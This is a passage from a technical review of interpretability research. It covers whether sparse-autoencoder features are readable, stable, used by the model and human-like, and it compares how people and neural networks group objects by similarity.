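|---|---|---|
| The feature is readable | A short description predicts when it is active | Label scores, compared with those from untrained networks |
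| The feature is stable | Training the autoencoder again produces it again | Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed |
| The model uses it | The output depends on it in the way the label suggests | Changing the feature and observing the output |
| It matches a human concept | It covers the same cases and works the same way across tasks | Borderline examples, and one change tried on many tasks |

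Most published label scores bear only on readability.

### Readable features from random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the untrained control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model label them and scored the labels.

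In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. When the researchers replaced each word in the trained model's input with new random numbers every time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance. The labels therefore depended on each word having consistent numbers, but not on the model having learned anything. The difference between trained and random weights was clearer in small models, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer models had found that label scores could be used to tell the two apart.

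Random weights can preserve superposition that is already in the input. If the input is a sparse combination of concepts, $x = Dz$, then a layer that multiplies it by random weights $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are active. Heap and colleagues also passed three sparse features in two dimensions through a small random nonlinear network, and all three were still visible in the output. The label "the word *lawyer*" can therefore correctly describe a feature of a random network.

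The features did differ in the range of words they responded to. With random weights, most responded to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores don't show autoencoders finding anything extra in trained models, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders find nothing extra.

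Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One version froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another did the same to the encoder's weights. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move only while their cosine similarity to the starting values was at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

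The experimenters compared these on several measures, including an editing test. For the sentence "Paris is in France", they copy selected features from "Tokyo" into the model's activations for "Paris". A perfect edit changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leaves the language as French.

| Autoencoder | Share of variance reproduced | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
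| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different autoencoder designs. The soft-frozen version had a label score of 0.88, and the fully trained one had 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match trained autoencoders.

That is true mainly of the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction that training might move it towards, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder has plenty of room to learn. The versions with completely frozen parts did clearly worse at copying and editing, but their editing scores were still high enough to show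 that a score of 0.6 is weak evidence of learned features.

In an experiment that is harder to explain away, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on them. When all the features were equally common, three of the designs reproduced about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions; one found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Reproducing the activations well therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features, which is a particular concern for auditors looking for rare behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism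 of current evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

### Features that change with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired up the features as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on a small Pythia model, 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

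Training more autoencoders increased the overlap between their features only slowly. Even among nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had good labels. One, with a label score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in another autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. A clear label therefore doesn't show that a feature will appear in other training runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

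Longer training increased the overlap, larger autoencoders reduced it, and the older design with a sparsity penalty was more stable than TopK.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what the unstable features are. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and calculated how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, though the researchers used a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose did. Most features reappeared either in nearly all of the other autoencoders or in almost none.

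Removing the stable features harmed both the copy and the model's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Each unstable feature was active less than half as often on average (0.18% of word positions against 0.44%), but because four times as many were removed, their combined activity was still higher. Labels for unstable features used the word "substring" more often than labels for stable ones (38.9% against 11.3%) and "phrase" less often (4.1% against 32.0%).

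Yet the unstable features were not just noise, because together those from one run covered much the same part of the activation space as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues think the runs describe the same space along different axes, as two surveyors might when mapping the same field, so a researcher might do better to interpret a group of such features together. They also built new autoencoders from features that had recurred across runs. These autoencoders were more stable than ordinary ones and copied the activations nearly as well.

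This does improve stability, but a stable feature can still be wrong. If law and French often occur together, every run might merge them, because the penalty rewards the same merger each time. Conversely, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an autoencoder can function well without reproducible features.

### Changing a feature to change the output

Readability and stability leave open whether the language model uses a feature. To test this, researchers steer the model. They set the activation of feature $f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, which moves the layer's activations along the feature's direction $d_f$:

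$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

The rest of the model then runs as usual. If the feature is labeled "baseball" and the model uses it that way, the generated text should turn to baseball.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with other ways to control a model. They took feature labels from existing autoencoders for two Gemma models, 500 for each of four layers, and treated each label as a concept to bring into the model's answers. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($u$). The total is the harmonic mean:

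$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/u}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so an answer that mentions baseball but ignores the question scores zero.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which trains the model further. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. They also did worse than difference-in-means, a simple method that takes the average activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the direction. Difference-in-means was also among the best methods at detecting concepts in new texts, in a test that included hard cases where a related word was used in a different sense.

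These results suggest that the labelled feature is often not the best direction for the concept in its label. Either the feature or the label could be wrong. The results don't suggest that the concepts are missing from the model, since a simple average found usable directions for them.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attribute much of the weak steering results to the features' labels. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each. Steering then came close to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute than full fine-tuning, but still trailed prompting. However, one of their filters selected features that were likely to steer well, so the result shows that some features work but may not hold for a typical feature. The method also needs labelled texts, which autoencoders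 were supposed to make unnecessary. Anyone who has such texts can compute a steering direction directly, as the difference between the model's mean activations on texts with and without the concept.

How much it matters that prompting works better than using features depends on the purpose. Prompting is the better choice for someone who wants text about baseball, but someone who wants to know what a feature does learns little from the comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that developers train these models to follow instructions.

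Other tests, known as "sparse probing", measure how well a few features can classify texts, for example by topic or sentiment. Korznikov and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.70 using the single best feature of a fully trained autoencoder, and the same accuracy using the best feature of an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with any topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues also cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study of sparse probing, for evidence that the features generalise poorly across tasks, and a 2025 report by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind for negative results in practical applications.

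### Concepts on the way to an answer

Steering shows that a feature can affect the output, but not that the model normally uses it to reach an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs to trace how features lead to an answer. To build a graph, they replace parts of the model with a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, run a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The graph is a hypothesis about the computation. Researchers test it by suppressing or exchanging a feature in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. A graph covers only one prompt, and any mistakes in the features or their labels carry over into it.

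Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran similar tests on Anthropic's Claude models without needing an autoencoder or a labelling program. They measured how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ of layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same word and at later ones, and averaged over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

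Multiplying this by the table that converts the final layer into word scores gives a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. The direction for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to produce "spider" now or later.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This means that later layers used the direction as information about an animal. It is much better evidence than making the model produce the word "ant", which is unsurprising because the direction was chosen for its effect on that word.

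On 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this one, the exchange produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the "ant" direction partly encoded the answer "6". If it did, exchanging the animals and exchanging the answers should have worked in the same layers. Exchanging the animals worked in earlier layers, which suggests the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number of legs.

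They also tested whether the rest of the activations mattered as much. For 90 questions, they averaged the activations over other prompts that implied the same middle step, then split this average into word directions and a remainder. The word part contained only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant word directions fixed, swapping the remainder worked in 6% of trials. Most of the activation associated with the middle step therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

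Whether the model uses a concept also depends on the task. Given a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" was active in the model whether it had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it or continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the activations changed the author it named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The experiment used only eight passages, but the pattern was clear. An auditor who finds a concept in the activations still has to test whether it affects the behaviour she is concerned about.

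She also can't conclude much from a concept's absence. When the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the active words. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model for the line's length.

### How close the features come to human concepts

A person who knows the concept "France" can use it to answer questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this general use by making the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for different facts. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. This is some of the strongest evidence that a language model has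 representations that work like human concepts, because a single change had the right effects in several tasks, although it failed in nearly half of the trials even at double strength.

The method finds only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The combinations of word directions it identifies account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The method can't test Freiesleben's guess that most of the concepts in a network are non-human, because it matches every direction to a human word.

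Sparse autoencoders are not limited to words in this way, but the labelling program still has to describe each feature in words. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the average label score was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Some of those features may stand for something that people have no word for. Others may be accidents of training or have badly written labels, and researchers can't tell from a low score which explanation is right.

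## Comparisons with people's similarity judgements

The methods for studying networks covered so far either start from a concept that someone has named or end with someone trying to describe a feature. Cognitive scientists instead ask people which things belong together and infer from the answers what those people were paying attention to. They then do the same with a model. If networks learn human concepts without anyone forcing them to, people and models should group things in much the same way.

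### The odd-one-out task

A participant sees three pictures, such as an abacus, a beetle and a bison, and picks the one least like the other two, without being told what to base the choice on. Most of the studies below use THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* that these objects allow about 1.06 billion triplets, and that some 12,000 people judged 4.7 million of them, or 0.44%.

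To predict the remaining choices, researchers use a method from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019). It gives each object $i$ a short list of weights $x_i$, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, and the probability that a person pairs $i$ with $j$, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

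A program adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that keeps most weights near zero, much like the one in a sparse autoencoder. Afterwards, researchers look at the objects with the largest weights on each dimension and give it a name. Here are invented weights for four objects:

| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 |
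| Milk | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For tomato, milk and table, the similarity is 2 between tomato and milk and 0 for the other two pairs, so the table is the odd one out with a probability of 79%. If wine replaces the table, the similarity is 4.5 between milk and wine, 2 between tomato and milk, and 1 between tomato and wine, so the tomato is the odd one out with a probability of 90%. The third object determines which shared property matters, although the weights for tomato and milk haven't changed.

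People often disagree about a triplet, so even the best possible prediction of a single choice is right only about two thirds of the time, compared with one third for random guessing.

An image network can't answer the question, so researchers compare its activations for the three pictures and treat the most similar pair as its choice. They fit dimensions to many such choices, correlate every human dimension with every network dimension across the objects, and pair the dimensions that correlate most strongly.

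### Same choice, different cue

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compared people's similarity judgements with those of VGG-16, the image network in which Bau's team found the airplane unit. The paper fitted 68 dimensions to people's choices and 70 to the network's. The most closely matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80, but the overall correlation between people and the network was only 0.55. The network relied more on visual properties, such as colour and texture, while people relied more on what an object is or what it is for.

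People and the network sometimes made the same choice based on different dimensions. Suppose a person groups things by whether they are food and a network groups them by whether they are red. Given a strawberry, a cherry and a hammer, both pick the hammer as the odd one out. Given a strawberry, a loaf of bread and a fire engine, the person picks the fire engine and the network picks the bread. High agreement can therefore hide a difference that only appears in triplets where the two cues conflict.

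### Language models

Du and colleagues gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two commercial models. ChatGPT-3.5 received a description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision received the pictures. The researchers fitted 66 dimensions to each model's answers, the same number as for people. They found that 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with some human dimension. Both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles.

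A correlation of 0.4 is far too large to be chance with 1,854 objects, but it is a loose match, because one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. People had dimensions for "red", "white" and "black", which both models lacked, while the models had narrower categories such as headwear and frozen treats. In one triplet, people chose by the colour red and ChatGPT by whether the objects were protective. VGG-16 differed from people in the opposite direction, with a bias towards appearance. ChatGPT's lack of colour dimensions is unsurprising, since it was given only dictionary-style descriptions, but that doesn't explain why Gemini, which was given the pictures, lacked them too.

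Gemini's dimensions predicted 63.4% of Gemini's own choices, or 85.9% of the best achievable accuracy. This shows that the model answers systematically, not that it agrees with people. In a direct comparison on 2,171 triplets, Du and colleagues found that even GPT-4 still differed notably from people.

Those models are now old. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* had newer ones rate the similarity of pairs, and reports that ratings from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were highly but not perfectly aligned with people's. The models had trouble reproducing the variation between people. This broadly supports Du and colleagues with a different task, but it doesn't show that such concepts arise without human influence, because people wrote the text these models learned from.

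### Training networks to group things as people do

The clearest evidence that ordinary image networks don't organise objects as people do comes from an attempt to correct them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, proceeded as follows:

1. They took a trained image network and fitted a linear transformation of its activations to the THINGS judgements. This "teacher" predicted 61.7% of choices on test triplets, close to the ceiling of 66.7%.
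2. They applied the teacher to ImageNet photographs, grouped the photographs by similarity, and had it judge a large number of new triplets.
3. They trained other networks further on these artificial judgements.

They also collected new human judgements, called Levels, on three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets contain three very different things, and fine triplets contain three things from the same category. In class-boundary triplets, the task is to identify the boundary between two categories.

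| Triplets | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Before the extra training, the worst network did little better than guessing on coarse triplets. But some networks were excellent at class boundaries, a skill that training on labels rewards. One network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of similarities in texture, colour or background. After the extra training, it represented lizards as similar to other animals.

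Some model scores exceed the agreement among people because the majority's choice counts as correct. If 62% of people pick the beetle, a model that always picks it is right every time, while people are right only 62% of the time.

This counts against the belief that networks acquire human concepts by default. But the teacher was only a linear transformation of an ordinary network. A linear transformation can stretch, shrink and combine what is already in the activations, but it can't add information about a picture. Much of the information people use to judge similarity must therefore have been in the network already, though not with the same weight people give it.

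The original training objective also matters. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained on very coarse labels matched people's similarity judgements more closely than any other network it compared, so a longer list of human categories doesn't necessarily make a network's groupings more like people's.

### Do capable models converge?

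A more ambitious hypothesis, if true, would make such training less necessary. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that deep networks are becoming more alike in how they represent data and are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. Phillip Isola, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world".

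Their main evidence compares models that receive different kinds of data. A vision model processes 1,024 pictures and a language model processes the matching captions. For each item $i$, one finds its ten nearest neighbours according to each model, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and calculates the average share in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{10}$$

The overlap and centred kernel alignment (CKA) both increase with the language model's ability. CKA is a score from 0 to 1 that compares all the similarities at once instead of only the nearest neighbours.

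Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can get higher scores without being more alike. One reason is width. For two networks of width $d$ whose activations are independent random noise, the uncorrected CKA on $n$ inputs is approximately

$$\frac{d}{d + n}$$

With 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, two networks with nothing in common would score about 0.8. Real activations are much less spread out than noise, so the effect is smaller, but it still grows with width. The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

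To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole calculation many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, since chance overlap is only about 1% for networks of any width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They write that the trend in CKA disappears, which slightly overstates the drop to 0.45.

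The dispute is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend, so models may still be converging as a whole. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the scores also differ in what they compare, so the contrast isn't only between near and far. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no agreement on what the models are converging to.

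*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more similar to each other (CKA 0.864) than trained ones were (0.612). The paper infers that the similarity left after training comes from shared architecture and shared data statistics, and is not evidence of a common model of reality. These results don't establish that, because training could remove the similarities between random networks and create different ones. But they do show that a CKA of 0.6 is unimpressive without an untrained control.

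### From agreement between models to agreement with people

Even complete convergence would not show that models share human concepts. If every image network represented lizards as similar to plants, the networks would agree with one another but differ from people. Two models' similarity scores can correlate at 0.9 while neither correlates with people's at all. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that convergence alone doesn't determine what a representation is about. Two networks trained on images that show boats only on water might share a "boat" dimension that actually represents water.

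Whether people judge similarity by the properties that models share is therefore a separate question. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) investigated it with 162 image models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They fitted 50 dimensions to each model's similarities for the THINGS pictures and scored each dimension by how well it matched its counterpart in every other model, corrected for chance. The highest score was 0.54, where 1 would mean that all the models had the dimension.

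Online raters then looked at the pictures with the largest weights on 1,059 of these dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared. In 80% of the most shared dimensions, they found a theme that was at least partly about the kind of object. This qualifies the result for VGG-16, since the dimensions that image networks share are more conceptual than the full set of dimensions in any one network.

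The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, getting 42% right compared with 37% for the other half. But guessing gets 33% right and the ceiling is about 67%, so the shared half covers only about a quarter of the distance from chance to the ceiling. The less shared dimensions contributed as much to each model's similarities as the widely shared ones did. Neither larger nor more accurate models shared more dimensions with the other models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that image models converge as they improve. Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as "far from complete".

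These results bear on Freiesleben's guess that most of a network's concepts are non-human. Unlike TCAV, this method can find groupings that no person has named. It found many that raters couldn't interpret, though some may be by-products of forcing each model's similarities into exactly 50 dimensions.

### What similar groupings leave open

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's evidence that people's similarity judgements depend on context and on the direction of the comparison. The formula for the odd-one-out task allows for context through the third object, but not for direction, because the similarity of $i$ to $j$ always equals that of $j$ to $i$.

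Agreement between a model's answers and people's judgements also doesn't show where in the network a concept is represented. Du and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen2-VL, on 48 objects. The similarities implied by its answers correlated with people's judgements at 0.70, but those computed from its activations correlated at only 0.42. The activations came from the end of the part that processes images, so the more human-like grouping may arise later, in the part that handles language.

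These comparisons also don't show that the model uses the same grouping for anything else. With an image network, the researcher makes the odd-one-out choice by comparing activations, and the network doesn't need to make that comparison to classify a photograph. Researchers would have to change the activations, as with single units and extracted features, to learn whether a dimension named "animal" affects how the network labels a lizard.

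Muttenthaler and colleagues came closer to such a test, because they changed the networks' representations through extra training and then measured performance on other tasks. When the networks had only one labelled example per category to learn from, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify. How a network groups things therefore seems to affect what it can do. But the training changed the whole representation at once, so the results can't show which dimension any particular decision relied on.
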